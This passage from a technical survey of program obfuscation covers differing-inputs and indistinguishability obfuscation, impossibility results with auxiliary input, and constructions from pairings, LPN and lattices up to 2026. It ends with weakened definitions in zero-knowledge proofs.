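A real adversary has code for C\*, not just black-box access. Garg, Gentry, Halevi and Wichs therefore also had to assume that there are a signature scheme, a hash function and a "special-purpose" obfuscator for which no efficient algorithm, given vk and the obfuscated C\*, can produce any valid signed message. If this assumption is true, general-purpose diO with arbitrary auxiliary input does not exist.

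Nobody has proved the assumption, and diO is not known to imply it. The black-box proof does not settle the question, because the 2001 theorem shows that a program's code can reveal information that queries to it do not. But the known attacks don't seem to apply. In 2001 the adversary gave a program an input that made it release its secrets, and C\* has no such input. It returns one bit and treats every program it receives the same way, including one that contains the obfuscated code of C\*. In other impossibility proofs, the auxiliary input was a program for reading the obfuscated code. The only auxiliary input for the adversary attacking C\* is vk, which could be the public key of a standard RSA signature scheme.

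Either diO or the special-purpose assumption has to be false, and an attack on the assumption is easier to check. For a particular choice of schemes, anyone can test such an attack by generating the keys, giving the attacker vk and the obfuscated C\*, and checking the signature it returns. Nobody had a successful attack for the existing candidate obfuscators. An attack on diO, such as the one using C\*, counts only if differing inputs are hard to find, and no efficient test can confirm that.

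Garg and colleagues concluded that general-purpose diO is "implausible", which seems the right weight to give the result. Anyone who believes in diO has to believe that every way of hiding a signing key inside C\* can be broken efficiently, despite having no candidate method for doing so.

Limiting the length of the auxiliary input might avoid the impossibility result. C\* is a circuit, so it accepts programs only up to some size. The sampler can make C\* large enough for any given obfuscator, but if the limit is fixed in advance, an obfuscator could be designed to output programs too long for C\* to accept. Replacing C\* with an obfuscated Turing machine, which accepts inputs of any length, prevents this but requires a stronger version of the special-purpose assumption.

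The same C\* is also evidence against extractable witness encryption, in which anyone who can decrypt must be able to find a solution to the puzzle. Suppose the puzzle is to produce a signed message that vk accepts. The adversary writes a program that tries to decrypt the ciphertext with whatever solution it receives, and submits it to C\*. C\* returns the encrypted bit, so the adversary learns the bit without seeing a signed message.

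### Versions of diO that survived

The argument does not show that any particular use of diO is insecure. Most constructions determine their own auxiliary input, which is unlikely to contain anything like C\*. A designer could therefore assume diO only for the auxiliary input that a construction needs. But each construction would then need its own assumption, and cryptographers wanted to build many tools from a few general assumptions.

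Using a fixed distribution of auxiliary input isn't necessarily safe either. The 2014 Stanford talk abstract *On Extractability (aka Differing-Inputs) Obfuscation* reports a conflict between diO and succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge (SNARKs), which are short proofs that only someone who knows the underlying evidence can produce. If collision-resistant hash functions exist, then for two specific distributions of auxiliary input, either diO fails with the first or SNARKs fail with the second. Obfuscating Turing machines with inputs of unlimited length had relied on both diO and SNARKs.

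Boyle and colleagues proved that every indistinguishability obfuscator for circuits is also a differing-inputs obfuscator for pairs that differ on only polynomially many inputs, so this restricted form of diO needs no new assumption. In the simplest case, C₀ and C₁ differ on a single unknown input x\*. If an adversary can tell their obfuscations apart, the extractor builds a circuit M that behaves like C₀ on the first half of all inputs and like C₁ on the second half.

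If x\* is in the first half, M computes the same function as C₀, so by iO the adversary can't distinguish M from C₀ and must distinguish M from C₁. If x\* is in the second half, M computes the same function as C₁, so the adversary must distinguish M from C₀. The extractor determines which half contains x\* by running the adversary many times on obfuscated copies. It then splits that half in the same way, and with 128-bit inputs it identifies x\* after 128 rounds.

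With d differing inputs, the adversary's advantage can be split between the two halves, but the differing inputs are split too, so at least one half keeps roughly the original ratio of advantage to differing inputs. The extractor follows every branch on which the advantage stays above a fixed threshold of ε/(dk), where ε is the adversary's original advantage and k is the security parameter. This works if d is polynomial, but if d is exponential, each differing input may contribute too little for the extractor to detect.

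The theorem covers the earlier example of a program that accepts x if f(x) = y, provided f is one-to-one, because that program differs on only one input from a program that rejects everything. It does not cover C₀ and C₁ in the counterexample, which differ on every valid signed message. The counterexample therefore gives no evidence against iO.

In *Public-Coin Differing-Inputs Obfuscation and Its Applications* (2015), Yuval Ishai, Omkant Pandey and Amit Sahai looked for a restriction that would still allow many differing inputs. They traced the problem to secrets that the sampler uses and then withholds. In the counterexample, these are the signing key and the coin tosses used to obfuscate C\*. Their public-coin diO requires the auxiliary input to be the sampler's random coins, so finding a differing input must be hard even for someone who knows everything about how the two programs were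 made. The counterexample no longer qualifies, because the coins reveal the signing key, and anyone with that key can sign a message and so find a differing input.

Requiring only that the auxiliary input look uniformly random would also block the known attack. But a sampler could still produce a random-looking string by applying a one-way permutation to a secret, and would then have information about the string that the adversary lacks. Ishai and colleagues knew of no attack that exploits this hidden information, but they preferred a definition that rules it out.

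Public-coin diO is still strong enough to obfuscate Turing machines with no fixed limit on input length, running time or memory. The best iO-based method at the time, by Koppula, Lewko and Waters, needed a limit on input length. The functional encryption scheme based on signed functions does not carry over to public-coin diO, because its programs differ on inputs that anyone with the signing key can find. In other proofs, the designer can still keep secrets from the adversary, as long as the two programs swapped at each use of diO would pass the test with all the coins revealed.

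### Auxiliary input and virtual black boxes

Auxiliary input had already caused problems for VBB obfuscation. An obfuscated program is usually one part of a larger protocol, and the adversary also sees the other messages. With auxiliary input, the VBB definition compares an adversary that receives the obfuscated program O(f) and the auxiliary input aux with a simulator that receives aux and has black-box access to f. Auxiliary input is called dependent if it may be related to the particular program f, and independent if it may depend only on the public family from which f is then drawn at random.

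The 2001 theorem used artificial programs, and Canetti and Wee had shown how to obfuscate password checks, so it seemed possible that most programs of interest could be virtual black boxes. Goldwasser and Kalai (2005), in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input*, argued that this was unlikely. They showed that, with dependent auxiliary input, VBB obfuscation is impossible either for simple programs that release a secret only to someone who enters the solution to a puzzle, or for every family of functions with enough pseudo-entropy, including all pseudorandom functions, or for both. Their result for independent auxiliary input needed no assumption but covered a narrower class.

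A function family has super-polynomial pseudo-entropy if some of its outputs can be replaced with highly random values without any efficient algorithm with black-box access detecting the change. Specifically, for every polynomial p, there must be a polynomial-size list of inputs on which the replacement outputs contain at least p(k) bits of randomness, where k is the security parameter. Such families include pseudorandom functions, as well as secure encryption and signature programs that generate their coin tosses with a secret pseudorandom function.

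Query access alone isn't enough to compress such functions. Suppose an obfuscated pseudorandom function with one-bit outputs takes up a million bits, and let I contain 1,000,128 inputs. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ programs of that length and 2¹⁰⁰⁰¹²⁸ possible lists of outputs. If the outputs were truly random, the chance that some program of that length produced them all would be at most 2⁻¹²⁸. Someone with the obfuscated code has such a program, but a black-box user can't produce one.

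### How iO rules out VBB obfuscation

In *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014) used iO to turn this difference into an attack. For dependent auxiliary input they needed only witness encryption, which iO provides. The auxiliary input is a secret bit, encrypted so that it can be decrypted with any program that is no longer than the obfuscated one and gives f's outputs on I.

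Anyone with the obfuscated program has a solution to the puzzle and can decrypt the bit. A black-box user wouldn't notice if the outputs on I were replaced with random values. The puzzle would then almost certainly have no solution, so witness encryption hides the bit from that user. The bit can be any yes-or-no property of f that queries don't reveal, so for each such property, some adversary can learn it from the obfuscated program.

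For independent auxiliary input, the sampler doesn't know f. It publishes an indistinguishability obfuscation of a program K instead. K takes any program of up to the allowed length, runs it on all the inputs in I, and applies a puncturable pseudorandom function G to the resulting list. It returns the one-bit result. Someone with an obfuscated copy of f feeds it to K and learns G's value on f's outputs. To show that a black-box user can only guess this bit, the proof makes three changes:

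1. Replace f's outputs on I with a random list Y. Pseudo-entropy hides this change from the user.
2. Puncture G's key at Y inside K. Almost certainly no program short enough for K produces Y, so K never needs the missing value and its function stays the same. iO hides this change.
3. Replace G's value at Y with a random bit. The security of G at the punctured point hides this, and the user is now guessing a coin toss.

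If iO exists for the programs in this proof, no pseudorandom function has a VBB obfuscator that is secure with independent auxiliary input. Although iO is the weaker definition, its existence rules out the stronger one here because VBB security with auxiliary input must hold whatever else the adversary has, including programs protected by iO. K can contain a secret key and still run on the code under attack, much as D did in the 2001 proof. K is now outside the program being obfuscated, so that program can be an ordinary one.

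Other strong definitions also conflict with iO. A one-way function is extractable if a matching input can be efficiently recovered from any algorithm that produces an output. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation vs. Auxiliary-Input Extractable Functions* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2013) uses punctured programs to prove that, if iO exists for all circuits, no one-way function remains extractable when the algorithm can receive arbitrary auxiliary input.

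The auxiliary inputs in these proofs are artificial, like the programs in the 2001 proof. Garg and colleagues considered it possible that most natural programs have VBB obfuscators that are secure with most natural auxiliary inputs. However, Bitansky and colleagues showed that requiring VBB to hold with auxiliary input is equivalent to requiring a universal simulator, which looks much less artificial. A universal simulator works for every adversary, given the adversary's code. The 2001 definition requires only that each adversary have a simulator, and gives no way of finding it.

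The proof of equivalence is short. A universal simulator can handle auxiliary input because that input can be written into the adversary's code. Conversely, an adversary can run its auxiliary input as a program. If this adversary has a simulator, the same simulator works for any other adversary by taking that adversary's code as auxiliary input.

Without a universal simulator, a practical attack on an obfuscated program might give no method for solving the hard problem on which the program's security was based. If iO exists, every VBB obfuscator for a pseudorandom function has this weakness.

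## 2013 to 2026: from broken candidates to constructions with proofs

All the uses of iO, and the proofs that rule out VBB with auxiliary input, depend on whether an indistinguishability obfuscator can be built. Garg and colleagues published the first candidate in 2013. By 2016, attackers had broken much of the cryptography built on the same tools. A construction with a security proof from well-studied assumptions came only in 2020.

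### The 2013 candidate

The candidate first turns a circuit into a long product of matrices. David Barrington proved that a circuit of depth d has an equivalent list of at most 4ᵈ steps, so a circuit of depth 10 needs at most about a million. Each step has two 5-by-5 matrices and the position of one input bit. At each step the user takes the matrix that matches the input bit, then multiplies all the chosen matrices. The product is the identity matrix if the circuit outputs 0, and a different fixed matrix if it outputs 1.

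Joe Kilian had found a way to disguise such a product. The owner multiplies each matrix on the right by a random matrix R and the next one on the left by R⁻¹, so that M₁M₂ becomes (M₁R)(R⁻¹M₂). The random matrices cancel in the full product, and the matrices for any single input reveal only the output. But someone with the obfuscated program has both matrices for every step. If steps 1 and 7 both read the first input bit, an attacker can take the matrix for 0 at step 1 and the matrix for 1 at step 7, a combination that doesn't correspond to any real input.

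Garg and colleagues therefore encoded every matrix entry with a multilinear map. A map of degree d lets anyone add encoded numbers, multiply up to d of them together and test whether the result is zero, without seeing the numbers. Extra random factors spoil any product that doesn't correspond to a single input.

This works only for shallow circuits, because the number of steps grows exponentially with depth. For deeper circuits, Garg and colleagues combined two homomorphic encryptions of the program with a small obfuscated checker. Boyle and colleagues later used the same arrangement for Turing machines.

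### How the multilinear maps failed

Maps of degree 2, called pairings, were already standard in cryptography. In 2013, Garg, Gentry and Halevi proposed a higher-degree map that uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Coron, Lepoint and Tibouchi soon proposed one that uses integers.

Encodings in both maps contain small random errors, or noise, hidden behind a secret mask modulo a large number. The public zero test removes the mask, and if the encoded value is zero, it leaves a small number that depends on the noise and the secrets. This number is too small to wrap around the modulus, so it gives the attacker an exact equation. In 2015, Cheon, Han and colleagues combined many such equations to recover all the secrets of the integer map.

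Their attack needed encodings of zero that a key-exchange protocol publishes but an obfuscated program does not. In 2016, Eric Miles, Amit Sahai and Mark Zhandry attacked the lattice map without them. They took two simple programs that compute the same function and ran obfuscated copies of both on many inputs. The numbers left over from the zero tests satisfied a polynomial equation for only one of the programs. An efficient algorithm could therefore tell the copies apart, which broke several iO candidates.

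Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022), in *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, describe the constructions of this period as either conjectured to be secure without a simple assumption behind them or proved secure from an assumption invented for that proof. Most went through cycles of attacks and repairs. Programmers working without proofs did no better, and in a 2021 contest for practical obfuscation, attackers broke all 97 entries before it ended.

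### Reducing the degree

The 2013 candidate needed a multilinear map whose degree grew with the program. Cryptographers understood pairings, which have degree 2, well, but *Indistinguishability Obfuscation Without Multilinear Maps* (Ananth, Jain and Sahai, 2018) noted that they poorly understood the security of any candidate map of higher degree. Researchers therefore tried to reduce the degree, and by 2017 they could build iO from maps of degree 3.

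That didn't help by itself, because attacks had already weakened the only candidate maps of degree 3. The required degree depended on how many blocks of the seed affected each output bit of the construction's pseudorandom generator. Using two blocks per output bit would have lowered the degree to 2, but attacks published in 2017 showed that such generators could not stretch their seeds enough.

Ananth, Jain and Sahai, and later others, combined pairings with new kinds of generators that had weaker requirements. Attackers broke some of these too. According to Jain and colleagues, studying where the attacks stopped working helped them find versions that resisted every known attack, though these still depended on assumptions few people had examined.

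### The theorem of 2020

Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, removed the need for new assumptions. They proved that iO for all circuits exists if four problems are hard enough:

- **Pairing groups.** In a group with a pairing, anyone can compute an encoding of xy from encodings gˣ and gʸ, but the result lies in a different group where no further multiplication is possible. The 2020 assumption, called SXDH, says that the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem remains hard in both starting groups.
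- **Learning with errors (LWE).** An attacker receives many linear equations in a secret vector, modulo a number p, with a small error added to each. The right-hand sides should look random.
- **Learning parity with noise (LPN) over large fields.** Most of the equations are exact, but a few have completely random errors. If the secret has ℓ entries, the fraction with errors is 1/ℓᵟ, for some δ between 0 and 1.
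- **Local pseudorandom generators.** Each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits, yet n seed bits give n¹⁺ᵗ random-looking output bits for some t above 0. With t = 1/4, a seed of 10,000 bits gives 100,000. Complexity theorists say that such a generator is in the class NC⁰.

Even sparse errors are a serious obstacle to solving LPN. In a simple attack, the attacker picks ℓ equations, hopes that they are all error-free, and solves them by ordinary algebra. If ℓ = 10,000 and δ = 1/2, only 1% of the equations have errors, but the chance that 10,000 of them are all error-free is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2⁻¹⁴⁵. The running time of every known attack is at least roughly 2 to the power ℓ¹⁻ᵟ.

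In 2022, Jain, Lin and Sahai showed that LWE was unnecessary. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Bilinear Maps and LPN Variants* (Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) then replaced the local generator with sparse LPN, in which each equation is modulo 2 and involves only a few entries of the secret.

| Assumption | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing groups | SXDH | decision linear (DLIN) | decision linear (DLIN) |
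| Learning with errors | needed | not needed | not needed |
| LPN over large fields | needed | needed | needed |
| Local pseudorandom generator | needed | needed | not needed |
| Sparse LPN | not needed | not needed | needed |

DLIN is the assumption that someone who sees gˣ, gʸ, gˣʳ and gʸˢ, for random x, y, r and s, cannot tell gʳ⁺ˢ from a random group element. Boneh, Boyen and Shacham introduced it in 2004.

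These assumptions deserve much more confidence than the earlier ones. Cryptographers introduced them for other purposes, such as public-key encryption, and attackers had years to work on them before they were used for iO. The problem of decoding random linear codes, which underlies LPN, goes back to the 1950s, but Jain and colleagues trace the exact version they use, with large fields and such sparse errors, only to a 2018 paper.

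### From functional encryption to an obfuscator

Garg and colleagues used iO to build functional encryption, in which each key reveals only one function of an encrypted message. The 2020 construction builds iO from functional encryption, using a method that two groups found in 2015.

To obfuscate a circuit C with three-bit inputs, the owner publishes four keys and one ciphertext, which contains C and an empty prefix. The first three keys each turn a ciphertext for a prefix into two new ciphertexts, one with 0 added to the prefix and one with 1. To run C on 010, the user applies these keys in order, keeping the ciphertexts for 0, 01 and 010, and then applies the fourth key to the last ciphertext to get C(010). A circuit with 128-bit inputs needs 129 keys.

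This works only if ciphertext length grows more slowly than output length. Each of the first keys outputs two ciphertexts for the next level. If a ciphertext had to be as long as the output of the function it supports, ciphertext length would at least double at every level, growing by a factor of 2¹²⁸ over the whole tree.

A table of a circuit's outputs has 2ⁿ entries for n-bit inputs. Earlier researchers had shown that if an obfuscator can hide the circuit in a program smaller than this table, of size about 2ⁿ⁽¹⁻ᵋ⁾ for even a tiny ε above 0, repeated compression leads to an efficient obfuscator. The initial obfuscator can take as long to run as printing the table would.

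### Building the encryption with one multiplication

Pairings give functional encryption for functions of degree 2, meaning sums of terms that each multiply together at most two hidden numbers. The user adds and multiplies encoded numbers, then compares the result with encodings of 0 and 1 to read off a bit. Jain and colleagues had to make general circuits fit this restriction.

The construction first replaces the circuit with a randomised encoding, a string from which anyone can compute C(x) but learn nothing more about C. Each bit of the string depends on only a few other bits, so the string is far simpler to compute than C(x). The encoding needs fresh random bits for every input, and storing them all would take more space than the table, but a local generator can produce them from a shorter seed.

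The computation is now simple, but its degree is still too high. Each output bit of the generator G must depend on at least five seed bits, and the known randomised encodings also have a degree above 2. LPN makes it possible to lower the degree to 2. The owner publishes a random matrix A and the vector b = sA + e + σ, where σ is the generator's seed, s is a secret vector and e is zero in most positions. Under the LPN assumption, b looks random and hides the seed. But b − sA = σ + e, which equals the seed wherever e is zero, so one can compute most of the generator's output from the public b and the hidden s.

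Two precomputed sets of hidden numbers make this a computation of degree 2:

- If each output depends on five seed bits, computing it from b − sA involves products of up to five entries of s. The owner therefore encrypts every product of up to three entries in advance, so that multiplying two encrypted numbers gives any product of five. This takes about ℓ³ numbers, which is a small cost if the seed is much longer than that.
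- Some outputs are wrong because of the errors in e. The owner knows the corrections, but encrypting one for every output would use up all the savings. Most corrections are zero, so the owner arranges them in square grids and factors each grid. For example, a 100-by-100 grid with 10 non-zero entries is the product of a 100-by-10 matrix and a 10-by-100 matrix. These contain 2,000 numbers instead of 10,000, and multiplying them has degree 2.

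Jain and colleagues call the result a structured-seed generator. The same preprocessing handles the randomised encoding, which completes the functional encryption scheme.

### Why the assumptions must be so strong

The theorem needs a stronger assumption than ordinary hardness. Its proof that obfuscations of C₀ and C₁ are indistinguishable switches from C₀ to C₁ one input at a time, using the fact that C₀(x) = C₁(x) for each x. This is another case of complexity leveraging: an adversary's advantages over all these steps can add up, so with 128-bit inputs its advantage at each step must be far below 2⁻¹²⁸.

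Jain and colleagues therefore assume subexponential hardness, meaning that the adversary's advantage is at most 2 to the power −kᶜ, where k is the security parameter and c is a positive constant. If c = 1/2, for instance, setting k = 65,536 makes the advantage at most 2⁻²⁵⁶, so even 2¹²⁸ changes add up to at most 2⁻¹²⁸. With only polynomial hardness, the 2020 assumptions still give functional encryption for all circuits, but the proof no longer establishes iO.

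The need to go through every input is related to a more basic difficulty. Nobody can efficiently judge whether an attack on iO has succeeded. Cryptographers call an assumption falsifiable if an efficient referee can play a game with an attacker and decide who won. For a one-way function f, the referee picks a random w, sends f(w), and checks whether f maps the attacker's answer to the same value.

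In the game for iO, the attacker submits two programs of equal size, receives an obfuscated copy of one, and guesses which it was. The referee must check that the programs compute the same function, because otherwise the attacker could win by running the copy on an input where they differ. Trying every input takes exponential time, and an efficient check for arbitrary circuits would also decide satisfiability.

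An attack can still be convincing if the attackers can prove that their two programs agree, as Miles, Sahai and Zhandry could. A referee could also demand a short proof of this from the attacker. In 2022, Abhishek Jain and Zhengzhong Jin studied programs whose equivalence has such a proof in a formal theory called PV. *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs*, by Jain, Jin and colleagues, reports that the obfuscated copies of these programs need not grow with the length of the input. Requiring such a proof excludes programs that are equivalent but have no proof of that kind.

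The 2020 theorem solves the problem differently for general iO. Any efficient attack on the construction would also give an attack on one of its assumptions, each of which is falsifiable. People can therefore test the security of iO by trying to solve LPN, even if they have never heard of obfuscation.

### Replacing pairings

Quantum computers would break the pairings in this construction. An encoding gˣ hides x only as long as discrete logarithms are hard to compute, and Peter Shor's 1994 quantum algorithm computes them efficiently. Anyone with a large enough quantum computer could read both the numbers inside the functional encryption and the obfuscated program. LWE, LPN and local generators have no known weakness of this kind, so researchers have tried to build iO from lattices alone.

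In most of the lattice candidates, the owner encrypts the circuit with homomorphic encryption, and the user computes an encrypted table of its outputs. The owner also supplies a short hint for decrypting this table. The encryption's security rests on LWE, but the hint contains information about the secrets and the noise, so the whole scheme is secure only if the hint doesn't reveal too much.

Hsieh, Jain and Lin (2025), in *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption*, compared the assumptions behind these hints. They use "attack" for a break of an assumption itself and "counterexample" for a break of a specific way of implementing it.

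| Assumption | What attackers found |
|---|---|
| Circular shielded randomness security | a counterexample that uses the hints |
| Homomorphic pseudorandom LWE samples | a counterexample that uses leaked noise |
| Subspace flooding | an attack on the hints |
| Private-coin evasive LWE, as used for restricted obfuscation | a counterexample that uses leaked noise |

The counterexample to the assumption about homomorphic pseudorandom samples exploits how a circuit computes one of the scheme's sampling steps. Whatever the sampling step is, some circuit for it makes the assumption false, so the designers have to consider which circuit they use.

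Hsieh and colleagues tried to remove both weaknesses with a new assumption, Circular Security with Random Opening (CRO). Its hints are random strings that show that certain ciphertexts contain zero. On their own, the hints look like random small matrices. They also satisfy an exact equation, so combining them with the ciphertexts in the obvious way reveals nothing about the noise. An attacker would have to combine the hints and ciphertexts in a less obvious way.

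Cini, Lai and Woo (2025), in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*, proposed a different construction at the same conference. Their hints are drawn at random from a public bell-shaped distribution, subject only to the requirement that decryption works. The proof uses standard lattice assumptions, including one from the older NTRU encryption scheme, and a new assumption called Equivocal LWE. Cini and colleagues give evidence for the new assumption and suggest where attackers might look for weaknesses.

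Both proposals avoid the known attacks, but so did the earlier ones when they appeared. Later papers have mostly given reasons for caution. *Zeroizing attacks against evasive and circular evasive LWE* gives the first attack on a circular version of evasive LWE that many researchers had thought safe. In *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) note that attackers have broken many of the new assumptions. They propose the smaller target of obfuscating only pseudorandom functions, then using ordinary LWE to get from there to general iO.

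Even standard lattice problems have not been proven secure against quantum computers. In 2026 a claimed quantum attack on the related dihedral coset problem alarmed cryptographers for about a week before it appeared to fail, according to Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert*.

*Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (Barhoush, Morimae and Movassagh, August 2026) describes post-quantum iO for ordinary circuits as an open problem. Nobody has built it from standard assumptions or ruled out such a construction.

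### Obfuscating quantum programs

Barhoush and colleagues' own result concerns quantum iO, which obfuscates programs that run on a quantum computer. One simple consequence of quantum iO is witness encryption for problems whose solutions are quantum states. They proved that, under a new complexity assumption, no proof of a certain kind can base this encryption on any falsifiable assumption that is true. Even quantum iO for programs that reject every input would provide the encryption, so the barrier applies to quantum iO too.

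A security proof usually gives a procedure, called a reduction, that uses any attacker on the scheme to break the underlying assumption. Barhoush and colleagues describe an attacker that breaks the encryption with unlimited computing power, and an efficient imitation that the reduction cannot distinguish from the real attacker. If the reduction breaks the assumption using the real attacker, it must also do so using the imitation. The reduction and the imitation together are then an efficient attack on the assumption, so the assumption is false.

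The result leaves several ways out. It covers only reductions that:

- send the attacker ordinary, non-quantum messages, all chosen in advance;
- keep the same security parameter;
- ask only about honestly made ciphertexts.

It also covers only obfuscators that output ordinary bit strings, whereas several existing proposals output quantum states. The complexity assumption is roughly that some of these quantum problems have no proof system with only two ordinary messages, even for typical instances. The shortest known protocol without idealised hash functions takes four messages, which is some evidence for the assumption.

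No argument of this form can rule out iO for ordinary programs. For those programs, the solution to a puzzle is an ordinary string that anyone can send in one message, so the gap that the proof relies on doesn't exist. The 2020 construction already achieves iO from falsifiable assumptions, if attackers have no quantum computers.

### Virtual black boxes in idealised models

Some cryptographers obtained stronger guarantees by idealising one component of the obfuscator. In 2014, Brakerski and Rothblum, and separately Barak, Garg and colleagues, proved that obfuscators similar to the 2013 candidate meet the virtual black-box definition in the generic multilinear map model. Adversaries in this model can use an oracle to add and multiply encoded numbers and test whether they are zero, but cannot see how the encodings work.

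This doesn't contradict the 2001 theorem, because the obfuscated code needs to call an oracle that the program D cannot call. The same was true in the imaginary world that Barak and colleagues described. Once a real map replaces the oracle, the attack works again.

The real maps also failed for programs unrelated to the 2001 counterexample. The 2016 attack showed that the obfuscator of Barak, Garg and colleagues, when built on the lattice map, was not even an indistinguishability obfuscator. The attack used numbers left over from the zero tests, which the generic model assumes an adversary never sees. The proof correctly ruled out attacks that only add, multiply and test for zero, but the model treated the multilinear map, the newest and least understood part of the construction, as perfect.

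In 2023, Jain, Lin, Luo and Wichs idealised a hash function instead. In their pseudorandom oracle model, a user picks a key k for a pseudorandom function and receives a public label for the key. The user can put the function's code inside other programs, while anyone who has only the label must query the oracle for outputs. They built "ideal" obfuscation, in which the obfuscated program reveals only what a black box would, from functional encryption. The functional encryption needs only polynomial hardness, so their construction also avoids the subexponential assumptions.

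A proof in this model is better evidence than one with generic multilinear maps, because cryptographers have much more experience with hash functions. The security guarantee still can't hold for every program once real code replaces the oracle, for the reason given in 2001. A designer who relies on it for a particular program is assuming, as with the random oracle, that security survives the replacement, and the 1998 counterexample shows that this assumption can fail.

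The pseudorandom oracle model can also serve as a step towards iO alone. A paper announced in October 2024 (IACR, 2024) uses LWE and evasive LWE to build an obfuscator for programs whose outputs look random, then uses the model to extend the result to all programs. In 2025, Hsieh and colleagues found counterexamples to the version of evasive LWE behind this kind of obfuscator.

### Running costs

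General iO has never been close to practical. Banescu, Ochoa and colleagues (2015) implemented the 2013 candidate in *Idea* and found it "far away from being practical". Schneier (2020) wrote in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* that even simple calculations would take multiple days with the Jain, Lin and Sahai construction.

Much of the computation comes from converting functional encryption into iO. For every input bit, the user must run the whole encryption algorithm inside a decryption. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, replaced this step with matrix multiplications. In a June 2026 revision, they estimate that their conversion is at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster than the earlier method. The security of Diamond iO depends on private-coin evasive LWE and another new assumption, and it also needs the pseudorandom oracle model to handle general circuits.

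That speed-up doesn't make the obfuscator usable. Suegami and colleagues estimate that the conversion now takes less than 10⁻³¹ percent of the total time needed to run an obfuscated program, and that decryption takes nearly all the rest. If the conversion took a billionth of a second, running the program would take more than 3 × 10¹⁶ years. These are estimates from formulas, not measurements of a working program, and Suegami and colleagues write that iO "remains far from practical".

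The Machina iO project, where Suegami works, nevertheless planned to build an obfuscator for programs with at least 64 input bits in the third quarter of 2026, according to a roadmap from PSE, a research group at the Ethereum Foundation. A full table of such a program's outputs would need at least 2⁶⁴ entries, so the obfuscator could not simply list them all.

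## Definitions weakened in zero knowledge, functional encryption and data privacy

Cryptographers adopted iO after proving that a stronger definition was impossible, and researchers have made similar changes in zero-knowledge proofs, functional encryption and statistical databases. The original goal in these three areas was that an adversary should learn nothing beyond some permitted information. Each replacement definition instead requires that the adversary find it hard to tell two situations apart.

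### Zero-knowledge proofs with few messages

A proof is zero-knowledge if a simulator can imitate the conversation without the prover, even when the verifier cheats. Such proofs are often used inside larger protocols, where a cheating verifier may already have information from earlier steps. *Definitions and Properties of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (Goldreich and Oren, 1994) therefore gives the verifier and the simulator the same auxiliary input. Proofs that meet this stricter definition stay zero-knowledge when run one after another, which the original definition does not guarantee.

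Goldreich and Oren also proved that two messages are not enough. Suppose the verifier sends a question computed from secret coin tosses r, the prover answers, and the verifier uses r to check the answer. A cheating verifier could instead forward a question it received as auxiliary input. Zero knowledge requires a simulator for this verifier too, and anyone can use that simulator to test the statement without a prover:

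1. Toss coins r and compute an honest question from them.
2. Give the simulator the question but not r, and take the answer it produces.
3. Check the answer with r, as the honest verifier would.

If the statement is true, the simulator's answer almost always passes, because the simulator imitates a prover who cannot tell a forwarded question from an honest one. If the statement is false, the answer almost always fails, since otherwise a cheating prover could fool the verifier by running the simulator. One-message and two-message zero-knowledge proofs therefore exist only for problems that an efficient randomised algorithm can solve by itself. *Lower Bounds for Non-Black-Box Zero Knowledge* (Barak, Lindell and Vadhan, 2005) showed that removing the auxiliary input doesn't make such proofs possible for the hardest problems in NP, under complexity assumptions and if the honest prover must always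 succeed.

Another way to save time is to run many copies of a short proof in parallel. In 1990, Feige and Shamir, in *Witness Indistinguishable and Witness Hiding Protocols*, showed that this can reveal the prover's secret. In their example, the prover knows the only number w for which gʷ equals a public value x modulo a prime. The verifier starts by guessing w, and then one of two things happens:

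- If the verifier reports a wrong guess, the prover gives an ordinary zero-knowledge proof that it knows w.
- If the verifier claims a correct guess, it must give such a proof itself. Once convinced, the prover sends w.

A single run is safe because only a verifier who already knows w receives it. In two simultaneous runs, a cheating verifier reports a wrong guess to the first prover and claims a correct one to the second. It then passes messages between the provers, so that the first prover's proof convinces the second to send w.

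### Proofs with a second witness

Feige and Shamir's replacement, witness indistinguishability, doesn't require a simulator. A witness is information that proves a statement, such as a route through a network that visits every node exactly once. A protocol is witness indistinguishable if no efficient verifier can tell which of two witnesses the prover is using, even if the verifier knows both. Every zero-knowledge protocol satisfies this definition, because the simulator produces a conversation without using a witness, and that conversation resembles the real one whichever witness the prover uses.

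Witness indistinguishability still holds when a proof is run many times in parallel. Suppose 100 runs use one witness and are switched to another one at a time. A verifier that noticed any of these switches could also tell the witnesses apart in a single run, because it knows both witnesses and could play the provers in the other 99 runs itself. Feige and Shamir could therefore repeat a basic zero-knowledge proof in parallel. If one-way functions exist, this gives witness-indistinguishable proofs for every problem in NP with a constant number of messages. *Derandomization in Cryptography* (Barak, Ong and Vadhan, 2005) needed only one message, under stronger assumptions.

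The definition gives no protection when a statement has only one witness, as with the discrete logarithm w in the earlier example. A prover can then satisfy the definition by sending the witness, because there is no second witness to compare.

Feige and Shamir solved the problem by adding a second witness. The prover publishes two independently generated puzzles, keeps the solution to only one, and proves that it knows a solution to at least one. Suppose a cheating verifier could get a solution to either puzzle from this proof with probability 10%. Someone who wanted to solve a new puzzle could then generate another puzzle with its solution, put the two puzzles in random order, and act as the prover using the solution they know.

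The verifier can't tell which solution they are using, so any solution it finds is for the new puzzle about half the time. This would solve the new puzzle with probability about 5%, which nobody should be able to do efficiently. The protocol is therefore witness hiding, meaning the verifier can't compute a witness from it. The second puzzle gives the security proof an alternative to switch to, like the extra branch in proofs based on iO.

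This is enough for identification, where the verifier must not be able to impersonate the prover afterwards, and for digital signatures. In Feige and Shamir's scheme, the signer has secret keys for two pseudorandom functions and publishes a commitment to each key. A signature contains the values of both functions on the message and a witness-indistinguishable proof that at least one value is correct. A successful forger could be used to predict a value of one function while the signer produced all the proofs with the key to the other.

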